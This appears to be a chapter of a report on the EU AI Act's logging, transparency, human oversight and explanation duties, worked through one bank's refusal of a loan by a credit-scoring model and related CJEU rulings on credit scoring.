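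Mahale proposes keeping the record of each decision for as long as the technical documentation, but does not examine how this would fit with data protection law. The proposal fits badly with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows an organisation to keep data that identify people only for as long as its purpose requires. Article 19 of the AI Act expressly gives data protection law precedence. Few applicants will complain, so a bank would struggle to justify holding everyone's income and payment history for ten years. However, the GDPR does not oblige a bank to erase data that it needs to establish or defend legal claims.

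A reasonable compromise is to keep the full record until the limitation period ends, or until any open dispute is over, and then to remove names, amounts and exact dates. What remains, "yes, yes, 14%, refuse", can still be used for statistics on version 4.2 and identifies nobody. In a model with hundreds of features, the combination of values could identify a person, so the bank might have to reduce old records to totals. The bank should write down its reason for each retention period before a regulator asks.

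Both retention duties cover only logs that the organisation controls. If the bank bought the model and the seller ran it on its own servers, the bank might control no logs. The Act requires the seller's instructions to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret logs. It doesn't guarantee that the bank will receive every field it needs, so the purchase contract should guarantee this. Mahale's specification would also require the filed documentation to list who holds each part of the record, with a shared identifier to join the parts.

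### A record of one decision

The Act doesn't name any of the fields below for a credit model. A field is marked "Implied" if the bank could hardly serve the purposes in Article 12 without it. The rest are good engineering practice, and several are also needed to answer the applicant properly.

| Field | Entry for the refused applicant | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Decision number and time | 0317, 14 February 2028, 10:04 | Implied |
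| Model version | 4.2 | Implied |
| Fingerprint of the model file | Code calculated from the file in use | Good engineering |
| Input values | Debt payments: yes; missed payment: yes | Implied |
| Source and time of each value | Application form: €2,400 and €900, read at 10:03; payment record: missed on 1 March 2027, read at 10:03 | Good engineering |
| Release of the feature code | 2.3, with its own fingerprint | Good engineering |
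| Output | 14% | Implied |
| Threshold and result | 10%, refuse | Good engineering |
| Human action | Loan officer opened the case at 10:07 and confirmed the refusal at 10:09 | Good engineering |
| Explanation settings | Empty | Good engineering |

The log needs a field for the threshold because the bank may change it later, and the current setting would then be wrong for February. Mahale's specification requires the provider to record the rule that turns outputs into a decision, with a version number and a fingerprint.

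The entry for human action should identify the person and record what they did, including any reason they gave for departing from the score. Companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Better evidence includes the reviewer's name, their authority to decide, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Even a good entry can't prove that the loan officer thought about the case, only that they had it open for the two minutes between 10:07 and 10:09.

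The last field is empty because anyone can read the reasons for this refusal from a four-row table. A bank that sends out feature shares from a method such as SHAP also needs to record the name of the method, the software release, any random seed and the **reference data**, the cases against which the method compares the one it is explaining. Without these settings, the bank may calculate different shares for the same refusal the next time.

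Mahale derived the specification from what is needed to estimate causes inside AI agents. No provider has tried to follow it, so its cost estimates come from reasoning, not measurement. Mahale argues that logging the source of a system's random choices costs nothing at the design stage but is impossible to add later. Similarly, if the bank didn't copy the payment record on 14 February, it can't go back in April and copy what was there.

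An inspector also needs to know that nobody has edited the log. Buscemi and colleagues include tamper-evident logs among their checks. A common method is to store the fingerprint of each entry in the next one. Anyone who later changes a "yes" to a "no" breaks the link to every entry that follows. An administrator with full access could still recalculate the whole chain, so the bank should give the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as its auditor, every day.

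Such a chain makes deletion difficult, because removing an entry breaks it too. The bank can keep personal data in a separate store and put only fingerprints of the data in the chain. It should add a secret random number to the data before computing each fingerprint, and delete that number along with the data. Otherwise, anyone could calculate the fingerprints of the four possible pairs of answers and see which one matched the applicant's.

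### From the payment record to the model

The field for source and time is a short form of feature lineage. For the missed payment, the full path has five steps:

1. At 10:03 on 14 February 2028, the bank reads the applicant's payment record, which lists the payment of 1 March 2027 as missed. It stores a read-only copy, the source snapshot.
2. Release 2.3 of the feature code transforms the date into an answer. It counts back twelve months from the decision to 14 February 2027 and finds that the missed payment is more recent.
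3. The bank links that code to the written definition of the feature in the technical documentation.
4. The bank stores the result, "yes", with the date to which it applies. This is the **point-in-time value**, the feature's value as it stood when the bank made the decision.
5. Software converts the two answers into the numbers 1 and 1 and passes them to the model in the order it expects.

The definition and the code need separate entries because they can disagree, and an inspector can find the disagreement only by comparing them. The snapshot has to be a copy, or a row in a table that the bank never overwrites, because a link to the live payment record shows whatever that record contains when someone opens it.

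Mistakes in the last step are hard to notice. Suppose the software passed the two answers to the model in the wrong order. The refused applicant would still score 14%, because both answers are "yes". Someone with high debt payments and no missed payment would score 8% instead of 6%. The bank lends at either score, so that person would have no reason to complain. To find the mistake, the bank has to log both the values that left the feature code and the values that reached the model.

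Several existing tools and formats record parts of this path. A feature store is a database that holds feature definitions and supplies values for training and live use. When developers build training data, it can look up each value as it stood on a past date, so that the model doesn't learn from information that was unavailable at the time. The part that serves live decisions usually keeps only the latest value for each person, overwriting it with each update. A bank whose feature store supports historical lookups could therefore still lose the value it used on 14 February.

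In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a vocabulary for describing where things come from. Its three basic types are entities, activities and agents. The applicant's "yes" and the payment record would be entities, the run of the feature code that produced the "yes" from the record would be an activity, and the loan officer would be an agent. OpenLineage is an open format in which data pipelines report each run and the data sets it read and wrote. A machine-learning bill of materials lists a model's components, such as its training data and software libraries. CycloneDX, a widely used format for software inventories, has supported these lists since 2023.

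| Tool or format | What it captures | What it lacks for this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Feature store | Feature definitions and dated values | The score, the threshold and often the live value |
| W3C PROV | Any path from source to decision, including people | A way to collect the data |
| OpenLineage | Which run read and wrote which tables, sometimes which columns | The values for one applicant |
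| Machine-learning bill of materials | Model, data sets and libraries, with versions | Everything that happened after release |

None of the four replaces the decision record. In a large bank they can support it, because the record can hold a run or version number that leads to details stored elsewhere. For a model with two features, one database table with the ten fields above is enough, and a lineage platform would waste money.

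### The replay of 3 April 2028

The bank can check a record with a **replay**, which runs the stored model version on the stored inputs to see whether it produces the recorded output. It must therefore keep the model file, the feature code and the software that runs them for as long as it keeps the decision records.

On 3 April 2028, an auditor asks the bank to reproduce the refusal. An employee loads version 4.2, confirms its fingerprint and recalculates the two features from current data. The debt payments are still 37.5% of income, so the first answer is "yes". The missed payment of 1 March 2027 is now 399 days old, outside the twelve months, so the second answer is "no". The model returns 6%, and the bank would approve the loan under the lending rule.

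| | Debt payments above 35% | Missed payment in the past 12 months | Predicted default risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record of 14 February | Yes | Yes | 14% | Refuse |
| Recalculated from current data | Yes | No | 6% | Lend |
| Replay with point-in-time values | Yes | Yes | 14% | Refuse |

The model, the feature code and the data are in order, but the auditor might suspect that the bank had altered its model or refused the loan by mistake. The employee has found what would happen if the applicant applied again on 3 April, which is useful to the applicant but doesn't explain the refusal. When the employee uses the point-in-time values from the decision record, version 4.2 returns 14% again.

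This replay confirms only that the model turns two yes answers into 14%. To check whether "yes" was the right answer to each question, the employee has to run release 2.3 of the feature code on the source snapshot, with the decision date set to 14 February.

Setting the date is not enough if the bank has kept no snapshot and relies on the live payment record. Suppose that on 10 March the applicant's previous bank admits that it set up a direct debit wrongly, and deletes the missed payment from the record. A search on 3 April for payments missed before 14 February then finds none, and the score is again 6%. To avoid this, the bank can store with every source entry both the date of the event and the date the bank learned of it, and keep old entries when a correction arrives. Engineers call such data bitemporal. The employee can then select only what the bank knew at 10:03 on 14 February.

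In that situation the bank needs both results. The 14% shows that it applied its rule correctly to the information it had, but the 6% shows that the information was wrong and that the bank should reconsider the refusal. If it reported only the successful replay, it would be defending a decision it had good reason to change.

Replays can fail for other reasons, and the pattern of the mismatch usually points to the cause:

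| Cause | What the bank sees |
|---|---|
| Someone loads the wrong model version | The inputs match but the score differs, by the same amount for everyone with the same answers |
| An engineer has changed the feature code | The stored inputs give the right score, but recalculated inputs differ for decisions made before the change |
| The bank has changed its threshold | The score matches but the decision differs |
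| A loan officer overrode the result | The score and threshold match, but the recorded decision doesn't follow from them |
| The live system filled in a missing value | The mismatches cluster around an outage at a data supplier |
| Two computers use different time zones | Only payments at the edge of the twelve months change the answer |
| The hardware or a software library has changed | Scores differ slightly, and decisions change only near the threshold |

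The last cause cannot affect a four-row table, but it can affect larger models, and it can affect language models much more. Mahale's specification therefore includes the software versions and processor type in the record.

A replay can also reach the original decision from the wrong inputs. Suppose another applicant, who has low debt payments, also applied on 14 February and missed a payment on 1 March 2027. The model gave a score of 8% and the bank granted the loan. If an employee recalculates the features from current data on 3 April, the score is 4% and the decision is still to lend. Comparing only the decisions would count this as a match, although the recalculated input and score are both wrong. The bank should therefore compare the inputs, the score and the decision separately.

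On the day of a decision, current data and point-in-time values are almost always identical, so a faulty replay procedure will pass any test the bank runs at launch. The bank should repeat the test on decisions that are several months old, while it still has time to correct what it stores.

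## Enabling the deployer to interpret outputs and oversee the system

The loan officer who confirmed the refusal of 14 February had the case open for two minutes, whereas an auditor can spend days on the records of a refusal. Articles 13 and 14 require the provider to give someone in the officer's position enough information to make sense of "14%" and a real chance to stop the refusal if it is wrong. This matters even in a bank that built its own model, because its loan officers know only what the developers tell them about it.

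### How transparent is "sufficiently transparent"?

Article 13 sets no fixed level of transparency. Under the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, the type and degree of transparency must let deployers interpret the output and let both provider and deployer meet their obligations under Section 3 of the same chapter. The deployer's obligations are mainly in Article 26, which requires it to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and monitor the system. A practical test of transparency is therefore whether the deployer can carry out these duties. If the screen said only "elevated risk", the bank could not monitor the model properly, because it would have no figure to compare with the defaults that followed.

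The applicant's right to an explanation comes from Article 86, which is in a different chapter from Article 13, so a software company could argue that its system is transparent enough for Article 13 even if a bank cannot use it to explain decisions to applicants. A bank that buys a model should therefore have the contract require the seller to provide the information it needs for those explanations.

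Recital 72 goes further than the article. According to the passage reproduced in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), deployers should be able to understand how the system works, judge how well it functions, and know its strengths and limitations. The recital also recommends worked examples where appropriate, and information suited to the knowledge a provider can expect its deployers to have. A loan officer, for example, knows about lending but may not know what a confidence interval is. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital creates no duty of its own.

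### What goes into the instructions for use

The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and a provider will find the first two hard to combine. One solution is a page for the people who use the score every day and a longer document for the people who manage the system. Article 13 lists the minimum contents, which for version 4.2 might look like this, leaving aside the provider's contact details:

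| Required content | Possible entry for version 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Estimating the default risk of individual loan applicants, not setting interest rates |
| Accuracy, and what may affect it | Default rates for all four groups; a recession would probably raise them |
| Known or foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | A payment missed through a bank's mistake counts the same as one missed for lack of money |
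| Capabilities relevant to explaining the output, where applicable | The screen shows both answers and the source of each |
| Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Error rates by sex and age group |
| Input specifications, when appropriate | The twelve months count back from the decision |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | The paragraph for loan officers below |
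| Changes planned in advance | New percentages each January, within the limits in the technical documentation |
| Human oversight measures | How to check an answer, correct it and override a refusal |
| Computing needs, lifetime and maintenance | Who updates the system, and how often |
| Log handling, where relevant | How to export a decision record, and what each field means |

The qualifiers "where applicable" and "when appropriate" let the provider decide first whether an item is required. A provider who omits an item should record why, since an authority may disagree.

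An accuracy figure can be correct and still mislead. Article 13 requires disclosure of the level of accuracy, "including its metrics", and the obvious metric is the share of cases that the system gets right. If each refusal counts as a prediction of default, the bank's rule is right about 9,090 of the 10,000 past loans in the technical documentation, or 91%. These are the 70 borrowers in the highest-risk group who defaulted and the 9,020 in the other three groups who did not. But only 550 borrowers defaulted, so a rule that never predicted a default would have been right 94.5% of the time. A loan officer who reads "91% accurate" will probably take it as a reason to trust a refusal, yet 430 of the 500 borrowers in the refused group did not default. The default rates for the four groups are far more useful to that officer than the single percentage.

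### What the overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. "As appropriate and proportionate", the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies
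- remain aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure

The wording on automation bias is weak because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of the bias, not that they can resist it. A provider could argue that a warning at the top of the screen is enough, even if it changes nobody's behaviour. But the same article requires oversight to be effective and to aim at preventing or minimising risks, so that argument would be hard to defend if the provider's own tests showed that officers ignore the warning.

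The officer may also have the power to override the system but change very little in practice. For example, the officer might be able to confirm a refusal with one click but need two managers' signatures to reverse it, or the software might email the refusal to the applicant before the officer opens the case. Article 14 requires a second person's confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, subject to exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

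The officer can discover that an answer is wrong, for example because a previous bank caused the missed payment, or that the model leaves out something relevant, such as a new job with a higher salary. The officer cannot tell from the score whether this applicant belongs with the 70 borrowers who defaulted or with the 430 who did not. For version 4.2, oversight should therefore concentrate on the two answers and the documents behind them. An officer can compare two amounts and a date in two minutes but could not check 300 features in that time, so the provider of a model with that many features has to decide which of them an officer should check.

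### The dispute over explanation methods

Researchers disagree about whether Articles 13 and 14 implicitly require explanation methods. Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023) that the Act neither requires explanation methods nor bans black-box systems, whose workings people cannot read directly. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul argue in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) that explanation methods are implicitly required because new laws oblige companies to disclose how an opaque model reaches its results.

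Panigutti and colleagues were working from the proposed regulation, and the legislators later added two items to Article 13: the system's capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output, and the information deployers need to interpret it. Both apply only "where applicable", which limits the support they seem to give the implicit duty. The first requires a provider to describe an explanation feature if the system has one, but is hard to read as a requirement to build one. Article 14 similarly mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what to take into account, which presupposes that some tools may be available but doesn't require any.

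The better argument for an implicit duty rests on the general standard in Article 13(1), which has no such qualifier. The provider must ensure that deployers can interpret the output. What this requires depends on what "interpret" means. On a narrow reading, the officer must know what the 14% refers to and how often such predictions are wrong. A provider can supply this information for any model, however opaque, by counting defaults. On a wider reading, the officer must also know what produced the 14% in this case. Recital 72 favours the wider reading, and so does the power to override, because an officer who cannot see the two answers has little chance of noticing that one is wrong.

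Even on the wider reading, the bank needs no explanation method for a four-row table. For an opaque model, a method such as SHAP may be one of the few practical ways to show what lay behind a score, so the implicit duty is plausible in that case. Panigutti and colleagues are therefore right about the text of the Act, while Sovrano and colleagues describe what many providers of complex models will have to do in practice. In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Pavlidis similarly argues that explainability is one of the Act's fundamental principles but that the exact techniques are still to be determined and tested.

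Sovrano and colleagues also scored ten explanation methods against the Act. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness and stability, and weighted each property by how strongly they thought an article required it. SHAP scored highest for Articles 13 and 14 together, at 0.84 out of 1. A provider should not put that score in its file as evidence, because ChatGPT proposed the initial ratings, which the researchers then revised, and they state that the scores do not prove compliance. The list of required properties is also their own interpretation. Article 13, for instance, mentions the robustness of the system, not of its explanations. The comparison also leaves out models simple enough to read directly, so a provider cannot use it to judge whether replacing the model would be better than explaining it.

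*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the same method. When features are correlated, the feature that SHAP ranks first can change if the developers retrain the model from a different random starting point. The paper concludes that a provider who relies on SHAP rankings from a single model in that case fails Article 13(1). This goes too far, because a deployer has to interpret the version it uses, and the ranking for that version is not wrong just because another training run would have produced a different model. The objection is stronger if the instructions present the ranking as a fact about borrowers, or if the provider retrains the model every January without updating the ranking.

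Supplying an explanation method is not enough if the reader draws the wrong conclusion from its output. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who uses SHAP to understand a model that predicts heart disease. The doctor sees a plot in which the share assigned to age rises with the patients' age, and naturally concludes that the model would predict a higher risk if this patient were older. In one of the paper's examples, the prediction falls when only the patient's age increases. The shares of the other features also change with age, but the plot does not show this. The paper proposes attaching a card that states which conclusions the explanation supports.

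European standards could settle part of the dispute. In its original 2023 request to the standards bodies, the Commission asked for design solutions that let users understand a system's output and measures that let them oversee the system, but it named no explanation method. The draft standards on transparency and human oversight are unfinished, so for now a provider has to justify its choice of method from the Act's articles.

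### What people do with AI advice

The results so far should worry anyone who relies on human overseers to catch bad outputs. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre report an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a generic one that discriminated. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, so they were willing to disagree with the AI, but they did not disagree more often when it discriminated.

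Changing the AI worked better, but only partly. Gaudeul and colleagues report that the fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the same research centre, concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. According to the European Commission's page on the project, interviews after the experiment pointed to a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation. The experiment compared two kinds of advice, so it does not show whether an explanation would have helped.

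In *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025), 294 participants played hiring managers and made 60 decisions, first alone, then with an AI that favoured either men or women, then alone again. Some also saw counterfactual explanations, which state which changes to a candidate's details would have led to a different recommendation. When the candidates were about equally qualified, participants followed the AI 70% of the time. Only eight participants noticed the gender bias.

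In the last phase, participants who had seen no explanations continued to favour the gender that the AI had favoured, while those who had seen explanations leaned the other way. The explanations evidently had an effect, but a manager who prefers women because an AI preferred men is still treating candidates unfairly. So few participants were aware of the bias that most were probably not correcting for it deliberately.

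*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used a proxy, a feature correlated with the characteristic. Explanations helped people detect the direct bias but not the indirect one. They also tended to make people agree more with the model's biases, both direct and indirect. For indirect bias, telling participants about the bias or the correlation counteracted this tendency and led to fairer decisions.

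A proxy is hard to see. The time-at-address input in version 4.1 of the bank's model, for example, could count against recent immigrants, but a loan officer who saw it listed as a reason would probably think of stability, not nationality. The officer would at least know what to look for after reading in the instructions that the feature lowered approval rates for foreign applicants.

The most encouraging result comes from parole decisions. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole in three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a fairness explanation, which showed visually how biased the AI was by ethnicity. To keep the historical bias in US court data out of the results, the researchers attributed identical criminal histories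 to black and white men and women. Participants showed significantly less bias by sex and by ethnicity with the fairness explanations than when they decided alone.

The explanations may not account for most of that gain, since decisions were only marginally fairer with them than with recommendations alone. The recommendations were balanced by design, so following them would have made decisions fairer anyway. The bias levels were random numbers, not measurements of a real model. The experiment therefore shows that people can make good use of a warning about bias, but a provider would still have to measure its own model's bias correctly before issuing one.

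Explanations have been no more helpful with ordinary errors. Daish and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice but no more accurate. In another, by Zhang and colleagues, adding explanations to the AI's stated confidence had no significant effect on trust and could make the joint decisions of the person and the AI less accurate. Günther and colleagues count *Discrimination Exposed?*, a 2025 paper by Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun on using explanations to detect discrimination, among the works that advise against such methods when the stakes are high.

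For the bank, this evidence favours instructions that cover where the model is weak and what the officer should check. A chart of the reasons for an output may mainly persuade the officer that the model is right.

### A paragraph for the loan officers

A provider could write the following without a single false statement:

> The credit score is 91% accurate. A score of 14% means high risk. The missed payment is the most important factor, followed by the debt payments. You remain responsible for the final decision and should override the score where necessary.

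An officer who reads this will rarely override anything. The accuracy figure is the one that a rule with no refusals would beat. The ranking is correct, but an officer might use it to tell the applicant to wait until the missed payment is more than a year old. In fact the bank would have granted the loan on 14 February if the monthly debt payments had been €60 lower, because €840 is exactly 35% of the applicant's income. And "where necessary" gives the officer responsibility with no guidance on how to exercise it. A better version is longer:

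> The score is the share of past borrowers with the same two answers who fell at least 90 days behind within 24 months. Here it is 14%, or 70 out of 500 borrowers. It does not show whether this applicant would fall behind. The score depends only on whether debt payments exceed 35% of income and whether the applicant missed a payment in the 12 months before the decision. A "yes" to only one of these leaves the score below 10%, the level at which the bank refuses. The score leaves out savings, a new job and the reason for a missed payment. Before you look at the score, you should check both answers against the application form and the payment record. If an answer is wrong, you should correct it and run the score again. If both are right but you know of something important that the score leaves out, you may approve the loan yourself, and you should record your reason. People tend to agree with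 a number on a screen, and we will not count a reasoned override against you.

Only the deployer can keep the promise in the last sentence. If a software company supplied the model, the bank would have to add that sentence, the 10% cut-off and the rules on who may approve a loan.

Good instructions don't prove that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the choice between checklists, which are simple but may be weak evidence of effectiveness, and tests with real users, which cost more and depend on the setting. For loan decisions, a useful test is fairly cheap. The bank can give officers 100 closed cases that ended in refusal, after changing a document in ten of them to contradict one of the answers. An officer who confirms all 100 refusals is right 90 times but catches none of the errors. The bank should therefore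 count the planted errors officers catch separately from the sound refusals they overturn.

The same test can show whether an explanation is useful. All the officers would see the score and the documents, and half would also see a chart of reasons next to the score. If the officers with the chart catch fewer of the planted errors, the bank should remove the chart, even if they say they like it.

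## Answering a person who asks why

On 21 February 2028, a week after the refusal, the applicant writes to the bank to ask why. Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Without that notice, few applicants would know that a model was involved. The bank now has to work out which law the request falls under, what that law entitles the applicant to know, and how to explain it in a letter that someone with no training in statistics can use.

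### The conditions in Article 86

Article 86 applies to Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *What are the rights provided by the EU AI Act* describes the excluded systems as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If such a system shuts down part of a heating network, a household that loses its heating cannot use Article 86 to ask why.

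The deployer must also have taken its decision "on the basis of" the system's output. Recital 171 is narrower and refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. If the loan officer had refused the loan because of a forged payslip, neither wording would cover the case. If the officer had given the 14% and an interview equal weight, the bank could cite the recital, but the applicant would have the better argument under the article, because a recital cannot narrow an article.

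The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. A refused loan almost certainly qualifies. The GDPR uses nearly the same phrase, and its recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Finally, the person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The word "consider" sets a low bar, so an applicant doesn't have to prove discrimination before getting an explanation. Often they couldn't, since the evidence would be in the explanation. A bank that asked for proof first would be adding a condition that isn't in the Act.

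### What the deployer owes, and when other law takes over

The bank has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the refusal of 14 February, the system's role was to produce a score, using version 4.2. The bank's lending rule turned that score into a refusal, and a loan officer confirmed it. The main elements are the two "yes" answers, the facts behind them, the 14% and the 10% cut-off.

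Article 86 sets no deadline for the answer and doesn't require the bank to reconsider. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC asks for guidelines that would fill some of these gaps. It wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request and, if they think they don't have to explain one, to say why within a short, fixed time. But Article 96 doesn't require the Commission to write guidelines on Article 86.

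The European Commission's published text of Article 86 limits the right to an explanation in two ways. EU or national law may restrict it for certain uses, such as police work. It also applies only "to the extent that" EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But the words "to the extent that" suggest that Article 86 still covers whatever the other law leaves out.

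This clause led some people to doubt that the right was worth having. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the Commission's first proposal for the Act did not include the right. The piece concedes that the right's added value is questionable if the GDPR already provides one, but argues that it can still be useful.

### Has the right applied since August 2026?

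The European Parliament and Council did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, so on a plain reading the right has applied since the general start date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, all guides to the amendment, confirm that this date did not move, but none of them mentions Article 86.

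Lawyers who wrote about Article 86 before the amendment gave the same date. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, wrote that the right would apply from 2 August 2026. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social ministry (Sozialministerium), gave that date for most of the Act's remaining provisions, subject to changes in the announced omnibus. Mahale, writing about logs, treats the right as already in force.

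A deployer has two arguments against this. The first, already mentioned, is that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

The other argument rests on Article 111 and is harder to answer. The article exempts both providers and deployers of older systems from "this Regulation" apart from the prohibitions, and therefore from Article 86. Every credit model in use in October 2026 was in service before the cutoff of 2 December 2027. Someone refused a loan in October 2026 could therefore have a right that is formally in force but no deployer to claim it from.

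Although no court has decided the point, the better view is that Article 86 will have no practical effect until 2 December 2027. Article 113 gives the high-risk rules their own dates, and SRD Rechtsanwälte also treat the new dates as the cut-off for existing systems. The applicant could counter that Article 111 refers to the start of "Chapter III", part of which has applied since August 2025.

Some applicants will wait longer, because a bank with an exempt older model could refuse them for years without owing them an explanation under Article 86. The bank in the example cannot claim this exemption because version 4.2 is too new. The GDPR does not exempt older systems.

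### The right in the GDPR

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR has restricted decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

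Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR also entitles the person to ask whether an organisation takes such decisions and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved", as well as the significance and likely consequences for them. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to provide similar information in advance. It normally has one month to answer a request and cannot charge for the first copy of the data.

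For years it was unclear whether this gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Article 22 does not mention explanations, and recital 71, which does, is not binding. It was also unclear what "solely" meant when software produced a score and someone else made the final decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has ruled on both questions, each time in a case about credit scoring.

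### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether someone will meet their payment commitments. In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the erasure of entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which elements it had used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whom to do business with.

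OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating such a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court also asked whether, if not, the GDPR rules out German legislation that sets extra conditions for using scores.

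Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22. The Court answered yes to the first question because three conditions were met. First, a calculated probability can count as a "decision", because the GDPR uses the word broadly. Second, the calculation was automated profiling. Third, it affected OQ significantly because, according to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

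The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally would not have the information. By treating the score as a decision, the Court placed the duty to explain on the company that knew how the score was produced. The scoring is then unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The Wiesbaden court had to decide whether German law provides a valid exception, which it seriously doubted. Michalsons also reports that the case went back to that court.

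The judgment applies beyond credit agencies. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the ruling, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems to credit agencies because both often do preparatory work for decisions. An employer that buys candidate rankings and rejects nearly everyone below a certain rank is in a similar position to OQ's lender.

The bank in the example is a less clear case because it both calculates the score and decides on the loan, so the gap that concerned the Court does not arise. The outcome may depend on how much influence the loan officers have. EU data protection authorities advise that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. The bank will find it hard to argue that people made the decisions if its logs show that officers confirmed 997 of the last 1,000 refusals,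 each within two minutes. It has a much better case if officers regularly correct answers and approve loans above the cut-off.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what counts as an explanation

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned a woman identified as CK. A mobile operator refused her a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order, arguing that because of trade secrecy it did not have to disclose more than it already had.

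The agency had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her. The score it sent her indicated very good credit standing, even though the operator had turned her down for bad credit. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court held that the agency's explanation was insufficient. The agency provided nothing more after the judgment became final, and the City of Vienna refused to enforce the judgment. CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court.

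That court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to hand over. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that CK could check this information, the agency would also have to provide a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the CJEU what "meaningful" information had to contain, whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what to do about trade secrets and other people's data.

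The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making worked and of its result. Its main reason was that people cannot usefully contest a decision without understanding why it was made. The explanation must cover the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. CK therefore had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used. If the "equal weighting" score differed from the one sent to the operator, the agency had to explain the difference.

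Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. That reasoning would not rule out a table with four rows, which a reader can understand. An organisation cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse for not explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. The Court did not make such counterfactual explanations compulsory, and they can be wrong or incomplete for a complicated model.

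The court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum, and it gave CK no direct way to test the explanation against other people's scores. But the words "actually applied" set a demanding standard. "We gave your data equal weight", though concise and easy to understand, would not meet it if the score sent to the operator came from a different calculation. An organisation needs to replay the calculation to show that its explanation matches.

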